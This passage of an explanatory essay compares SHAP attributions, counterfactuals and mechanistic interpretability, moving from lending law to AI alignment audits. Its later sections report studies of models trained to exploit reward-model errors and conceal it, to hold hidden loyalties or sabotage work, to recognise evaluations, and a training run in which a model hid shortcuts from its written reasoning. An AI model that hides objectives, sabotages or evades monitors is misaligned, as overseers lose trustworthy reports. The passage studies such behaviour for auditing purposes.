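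Now suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with a similar name. If the lender corrects the record, the applicant's risk falls to 21% in model one, and the lender still refuses her. In model two it falls to 16%, and she gets the loan. The error changes the decision only in model two, so someone contesting the decision would want to know which model the lender uses.

SHAP's own extensions can separate the two cases. Interaction values would assign 5 points to each problem and none to the pair in model one, but none to either problem alone and 10 to the pair in model two. The explanation error would be zero in model one, while in model two the additive explanation would be 5 points too high for an applicant with only one of the problems. But a lender can answer the applicant's question without game theory by running the model once more with the missed payment removed.

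A counterfactual can leave out just as much. In model two, the applicant would have got the loan with either a lower debt ratio or no missed payment. If the letter mentions only the debt ratio, she may never discover the false record. The SHAP values would have shown her both factors. This is a good reason to send both kinds of explanation, especially since the court said that the main purpose of the information is to help people give their view and contest the decision.

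Counterfactuals are less reliable as advice about the future. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. A bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again at 34, assuming that being older will not change the model's decision and that a balance above $14,000 cannot hurt her application. In a complex model both assumptions can be false, even though the bank's statement was correct at the time.

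Their remedy is another version of the explanation card they propose for SHAP. In an example using German credit data, the card advises an applicant to increase her savings to 100 marks, but says this will work only if she does not open a checking account. It also warns that changing jobs or having a different number of dependants may change the decision. An applicant who didn't know about the checking account condition, strange as it sounds, could follow the advice and still be refused.

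### Reason codes and action codes

When American lenders refuse credit, they already give the applicant reason codes, which state the principal reasons for the refusal and are similar to a short list of attributions. Lundberg told Podcast.__init__ that he had taken part in a week-long hackathon on improving these explanations for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending.

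Lundberg came to think that applicants want explanations for different purposes. Some want to find bad data, such as a typing error or traces of identity theft. Explanations also put pressure on lenders to be fair, since a lender would face awkward questions if it had to name an applicant's taste in music as the main reason for its decision. For both purposes, the applicant needs to know what mattered most. But an applicant may also want a better score, which requires knowing which change would be easy to make and have a large effect. Lundberg calls this information an action code.

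The main reason for a decision and the most practical way to change it can involve different features, even in a simple additive model. Suppose each point of debt ratio adds half a percentage point of risk, and each recent credit application adds two. An applicant's debt ratio is 12 points above average, and she has made one more application than average. SHAP attributes 6 percentage points to her debt ratio and 2 to her applications, so her debt ratio is the main reason. But one fewer application would lower her risk as much as cutting her debt ratio by four points, which could take her months. SHAP measures how far each of her values moves the prediction from the average. To decide what to change, she needs to know the slope, which is how much the prediction changes with each step she takes.

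Lundberg said that SHAP suits the first question as well as many other methods, and probably better than most. He called it the wrong method for finding the nearest change that would alter the outcome, and recommended counterfactual tools instead. He thought people should get action codes as well as reason codes, though he left that decision to others. He also declined to say what governments mean by the explanations their laws require.

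His position is more modest than Molnar's and fits the European judgment better. SHAP summarises the answers to many what-if questions. The applicant in model two needs the answer to one of them, but the average of 0 and 10 does not show that answer.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* also objects that technical accounts of explanation overlook whether the recipient can act on an explanation and how people justify legal findings. For example, even a perfect attribution shows a loan applicant only that a missed payment counted for 5 points. It includes no argument about whether the lender was entitled to count it.

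### What an applicant can infer

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that the problem in the two-model example is much more general.

Their test starts with all the models a lender might be using. Once the applicant learns her prediction, she can rule out every model that would have given a different one. The explanation may let her rule out more. It counts as informative if the remaining set of models is less complex than the set left by the prediction alone, where complexity is judged by how well the models in a set could fit random noise. In the example, an applicant who hears "26%" cannot tell model one from model two, and also hearing "5 and 5" does not help her.

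SHAP values are informative in this sense if the applicant knows that the lender's decision tree is shallow, but not if the lender might be using any decision tree. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations for single predictions, in their current form, are unlikely to be appropriate under the AI Act unless the developer discloses information about how simple the model is or how stable the explanation is for similar people.

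The theorem covers any decision tree, including many that no sensible lender would build, so it does not show that SHAP values for a typical credit model are worthless. But the applicant cannot know whether the model is sensible, so the lender must bear the burden of showing that it is.

Günther and colleagues also cite *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, which covers attribution methods with two properties that SHAP has. These methods satisfy local accuracy, and their attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each. If the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks are, someone who uses such attributions to infer how a model would respond to a change in a feature may do no better than random guessing.

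This too is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people in practice. But it suggests that Molnar was wrong to base compliance on the fact that SHAP values add up, because that property, which makes them look complete, is one of the theorem's assumptions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, as the lender does when it removes the missed payment and runs the application again.

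### When the lender chooses the explanation

A bank's model validators and developers work for the same employer, but a lender computes explanations for people it has refused, whose interests oppose its own. Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg argued in 2022 that this conflict of interest makes post hoc explanations unsuitable for many of the purposes lawmakers have in mind. Different methods and settings give different answers, and there is usually no agreed way to pick the right one, so the lender can choose whichever suits it.

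A lender can sometimes reverse the sign of a SHAP attribution without falsifying anything, by choosing a different background distribution. A dishonest lender could also design the model itself to produce misleading explanations, as Slack and colleagues have shown.

In the interview, Lundberg responded to the second problem by saying that someone almost always has to engineer such deception. He was more worried about developers who train a model until its explanations look acceptable. If a lender penalises its model for giving weight to an applicant's postcode but still rewards accuracy, and postcode helps predict default, then training favours any model that uses the information while keeping the attribution small, even if no one at the lender intends this.

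Fixed standards would solve much of the first problem. A regulator could specify the reference group, the way to fill in unknown features and the scale of the output, and require every lender to use them. Lenders could then no longer choose the version that makes them look best, and an auditor with access to the model could recompute the numbers. The Court of Justice already requires companies to show disputed trade secrets to an authority or a court, which could act as such an auditor.

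Companies that follow the EU's forthcoming technical standards will be presumed to comply with the AI Act. But Günther and colleagues discuss those standards in connection with Article 13, and the letter to the applicant falls under Article 86. Also, no standard for computing SHAP values would distinguish model one from model two, because both would comply with it and both would have SHAP values of 5 and 5. To distinguish them, the standard would also have to require interaction values or a counterfactual.

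Witzel and colleagues would go further. In a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, they call post hoc explanations a "guestimate" and argue that in lending, health care and law enforcement they should be a last resort, if regulators allow them at all. They want policy to state, for each use and audience, whether a post hoc explanation is acceptable or the model itself must be interpretable, as Rudin also proposed.

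Asking regulators to make that distinction is reasonable, since a law that only requires "explainability" leaves the choice to the company. "Guestimate" is unfair to SHAP on tree models, where the values are exact and the loss comes from summarising them. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider also have a commercial interest, since they are executives of PolyML, which sells an alternative. The alternative they describe identifies the most important features before anyone builds the model, which they say makes the model fully interpretable whatever algorithm it uses. But models one and two use the same two features, and an applicant who knew this would still not know whether correcting one of them would get her the loan.

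## Why many alignment researchers look inside the model instead

Unlike a loan applicant who wants a lender's decision explained, someone checking whether an advanced AI system is safe may not know which output to ask about, because the harmful one may not have happened yet. Alignment researchers try to ensure that AI systems pursue the objectives their developers intend, but a system can give acceptable answers for a long time while pursuing something else. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls such systems "right for the wrong reasons".

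*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes why a model made a particular decision from how it solves a whole class of problems. SHAP addresses the first question by measuring which inputs affected the output. Mechanistic interpretability addresses the second by trying to identify the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to do this. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei repeats Olah's remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". No programmer wrote the rules these systems follow, so an auditor cannot get them by asking the developers.

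Attributions can miss a hidden rule. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who types a certain code into the comments box and otherwise ignores the box. If neither an applicant nor anyone in the background distribution has typed the code, swapping her comments for theirs never changes the prediction, so the SHAP value for the comments box is exactly zero. It will be zero for every other applicant too, until someone uses the code.

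Researchers can prefer to look inside the model without dismissing attribution. Sharkey and colleagues cite Lundberg and Lee, and treat attribution as a necessary tool with known flaws. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, left input attribution out of their survey of more than 300 works, but added that this did not make it less valuable for building safer AI. They focused on inner methods partly because these are suited to finding knowledge that a model has but does not display, which could contribute to deception. Stephen Casper of MIT co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent opinions, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that their paper does not necessarily represent each author's views.

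### Attribution tools and planted faults

Casper also led a test of whether attribution tools can find a hidden rule when the user already has examples of it at work. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in an image classifier by tampering with a small part of its training data. One fault made the network label almost any picture a bullfrog if it contained a smiley-face sticker. Another made it more likely to label a picture a cicada if it contained a fork.

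For the attribution test, the researchers used only the faults that a sticker triggers. They ran 16 tools on two networks, using 100 images that contained the stickers, and measured how closely each tool's map of important pixels matched the sticker's position. For comparison, they included an edge detector, which outlines shapes in a picture and uses no information about the network.

Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other tools, including one that estimates Shapley values by sampling, did modestly better on average. Kernel SHAP and GradientSHAP, a variant that uses gradients, were not among the five.

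This is a poor result for SHAP on images, especially since an auditor would rarely start with pictures that contain the trigger. But the test used older image classifiers and only a few stickers. Kernel SHAP may have done badly partly because each image had about 50,000 pixels, so it could sample very few of the possible combinations. Occlusion may have done well because a sticker is a compact patch. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion struggles with very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

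Looking inside the network also did poorly. In a second experiment, Casper and colleagues used nine tools that generate or select images likely to trigger a fault, and asked 1,000 people to identify the trigger from eight options. No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time. Two of the tools produced pictures of what individual neurons inside the network respond to, and these were less helpful than pictures made for the output neuron. The study is evidence against relying on pixel attributions, but it doesn't support studying neurons one at a time.

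### A language model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a test closer to what alignment researchers worry about. The researchers trained a version of Claude on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when it does not belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to avoid admitting it. The model went on to exploit the other five as well, so it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

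SHAP would probably have missed this objective. If a user asked for a soup recipe and the model added chocolate, SHAP would presumably attribute the word "chocolate" to words in the request such as "recipe". A model that had only learned to put chocolate in recipes could have the same attributions, much like the two lending models with equal SHAP values. Only the first model has the objective of scoring well with reward models, and no word in the request corresponds to that objective.

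Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had learned its behaviour. Teams 1 and 2 could use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many components that people can often match to concepts. Researchers call these components features too, although they are inside the network and are not inputs.

| Team | What it used | Researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
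|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training data and sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Training data, sparse autoencoders and prompts | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Training data and prompts | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Prompts only | Over 70 | No |

A single researcher on team 1 reached the fastest solution by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking at which internal features became active. One feature concerned errors in reward models and led the researcher to the invented documents, which made up only 0.01% of the main body of training text.

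Marks and colleagues found afterwards that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning could have reproduced that team's solution, so the result is weaker evidence for looking inside the model than it first appears. Team 3 succeeded without examining the network's internals. Its members wrote the opening words of the model's answer, as if the model were making private notes, and let it continue. All three successful teams had the training data, which team 4 lacked. Team 4 also came from outside Anthropic, and the teams differed in size and experience, so the hours each team took are a poor guide to which technique is best.

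### The case for changing the input

Lundberg has argued for studying models from the outside. In a 2021 interview with Podcast.__init__, he said that as models get bigger, it becomes easy to look inside and find pieces that seem to behave as expected. He was leaning more and more towards "just changing the input and seeing the behavior", because this tests the whole system and requires fewer assumptions. With transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, he had found this more useful than looking at attention maps, which show how strongly the network weights different parts of a text.

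Lundberg also conceded a good deal to SHAP's critics. Some of SHAP's own algorithms pass credit backwards through a network, and he said their results were "scrambled" after 50 layers. Starting only about ten layers from the output gave more reasonable results. Methods that run the whole model avoid this problem, but they still need meaningful units, and single pixels or slices of a sound wave mean little by themselves. As one remedy, he mentioned Been Kim's work on concept vectors, which represent human concepts as directions in a network's internal activity. So even Lundberg thought that good units for explanations might have to come from inside the model.

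The hidden-objective study supports his preference in one respect. Marks and colleagues showed that their model had the objective by changing its input, without needing to look inside it. They gave the model several invented news articles, one of which reported a new error in reward models, such as favoring blocks of computer code, and asked about a different article. The model's answers included the favored feature more often than when the article attributed the same preference to other groups, such as mathematicians.

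But Marks and colleagues knew what to test for because they had trained the model to have the objective. Team 4 did not know what to test for and failed to find the objective. Amodei also objects that a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether it is deceptive. He compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

More recent tests suggest that changing the input can work better than this comparison implies. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

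With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most helpful added tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for a text, which the model under investigation then continued. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped with one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. For that group, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any group.

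These figures do not prove Lundberg right. The best prompting tools lost most of their advantage on models that had learned from demonstrations and had received the stronger training against confessing, which are probably the closest to a model that hides its objectives well. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to use a tool well even when the tool found relevant evidence, so a more capable investigator might get more from the internal tools. None of the 13 sets included SHAP or any other input attribution method.

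An audit can also succeed by examining behaviour alone if the model doesn't try to hide what it is doing. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher who reviewed the models' conversations with an automated auditor correctly identified all five within two hours. The auditor's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations obscured the incriminating ones. A bank that looked only at average SHAP values could miss a rare but serious fault for the same reason.

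### Doubts among those who look inside

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has raised some of the strongest doubts about the field. Introducing a September 2025 interview with him on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Rob Wiblin wrote that Nanda now thought the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead", because he saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what an AI is thinking. In the interview, Nanda said that researchers need a portfolio of methods, each adding some confidence that a system is safe.

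Nanda (2025) explained what had changed in a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He said his team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders without learning whether they were useful. When the team tried them on practical tasks, the autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. One such tool is the linear probe, a small linear model that learns to recognise a concept from the network's internal activity.

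Nanda's favourite example involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first appeared to behave perfectly in Anthropic's tests for misalignment but turned out to be good at recognising that it was being tested. Researchers recorded its internal activity on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted one from the other. By removing this difference from the network as it ran, they could get the model to treat the tests as real, which let them measure its behaviour again. They had to change the model's internal activity to do this, but they did not need to understand how the model worked.

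Nanda's position is therefore closer to Lundberg's than the usual division between the two fields suggests. His team's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, including prompting, and try more complicated ones only when those fail. Nanda speaks only for his own team, and Amodei was much more optimistic in April 2025. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, and Anthropic was aiming for it to detect most problems by 2027.

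### Attribution inside the network

Researchers who do look inside the model soon need to know which of its many components mattered, which is a version of the question SHAP answers. Amodei gives the example of asking Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

To test whether a component represents Texas, a researcher can run the model on the original question and on the same question with San Diego in place of Dallas. She then copies the component's activation from the San Diego run into the Dallas run and measures how much less likely "Austin" becomes relative to "Sacramento". This method, called activation patching, is a direct test, but it takes a separate run for every component.

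Attribution patching, which Sharkey and colleagues describe briefly, estimates the result without those runs:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{San Diego}} - a_{\text{Dallas}}) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here a is the component's activation and m is the output measure, in this case the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". The last term is the gradient, the rate at which m changes with a, measured in the Dallas run. If the activation is 2 for Dallas and 0.5 for San Diego, and the gradient is 3, the estimated effect is (0.5 − 2) × 3 = −4.5. Estimating the effect of every component takes only the two runs and a single backward pass through the network, which computes all the gradients together.

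This is the same calculation that gives SHAP values for a linear model. In the earlier lending example, a debt ratio 12 points above average contributed 12 × 0.5, or 6. In attribution patching, the San Diego prompt takes the place of the background distribution. Only the formula is the same, though, because attribution patching derives it by approximating the network with a linear function, not by averaging over the orders in which features can be added.

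A neural network is not linear, so the estimate can be wrong. If changes in the component's activation below 1 don't affect the output, moving from 2 to 0.5 has the same effect as moving from 2 to 1, and the true effect is −3 instead of the estimated −4.5. Räuker and colleagues note that gradient-based explanations in general are only as valid as the linear approximation behind them. A researcher can use attribution patching to pick out promising components, then check those few with activation patching.

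An attribution graph extends the idea to chains of steps. It shows the internal features that are active on one prompt, with arrows for how much each contributes to the next, such as from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To draw it, researchers replace parts of the network with an approximation in which, for that prompt, the contributions to each feature add up. The approximation does not match the original network perfectly, so, as with Lundberg's explanation error, a neat account may leave out something important.

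Researchers have also applied the game theory behind SHAP inside networks, with neurons instead of input features as the players. The effect of removing one neuron can depend on which others are missing, just as the effect of a missed payment can depend on the debt ratio. According to Räuker and colleagues, researchers have dealt with this by computing a Shapley value for each neuron, and have used the results to find neurons to remove or modify to reduce bias or make a network more robust. But Räuker and colleagues add that Shapley values are limited as causal explanations.

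The most direct way to use SHAP on language models is still to apply it to their inputs. For example, Lundberg's package can hide parts of a sentence and measure the effect on each word of its translation. A long text has too many combinations of parts to try them all, so the package uses the structure of the input to decide what to hide. For images, it cuts the picture in half, tests both halves, and divides the more important one again. Lundberg said he used SHAP in his own work to check which part of a sentence had caused a language model's mistake. SHAP suits this task because the mistake has already happened and the investigator knows which output to explain.

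### Training a model to give the right explanation

Lundberg worried about developers training a model until its explanations look acceptable, but he had experimented with such training himself. He and his colleagues used a gradient-based extension of Shapley values to train neural networks to keep certain attributions small or smooth. He told Podcast.__init__ that this worked for shallow networks but less well for very deep ones, and he advised great caution. With this kind of training, he said, "you're incentivizing your model to lie", and although models have no emotional reason to lie, they are very good at following incentives.

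Google reported something similar in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A model produces its own written reasoning, so it can simply leave out a shortcut it used. SHAP values come from a separate calculation on the model's outputs, so a model can change them only by responding differently to the inputs that SHAP tries, for instance by relying on a correlated feature. Google's result therefore supports Lundberg's general point about incentives, but it does not show how often training on SHAP values would produce misleading ones. The same concern applies to training a model against a linear probe or an internal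 feature, since the model may learn to avoid the detector and keep the behaviour.

### Looking inside for the lender's sake

Amodei's essay briefly connects this research to lending law. He writes that the opacity of AI systems is "literally a legal blocker" in some applications, such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. He also says that Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries that value explanations highly.

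A better view of a network's internals could help a bank's validators, who currently have little to examine except the network's behaviour and attributions. The benefit to a person refused a mortgage is less clear. Most applicants would find an attribution graph with hundreds of internal features hard to use, and the Court of Justice of the European Union does not accept a description of every step as a sufficient explanation.
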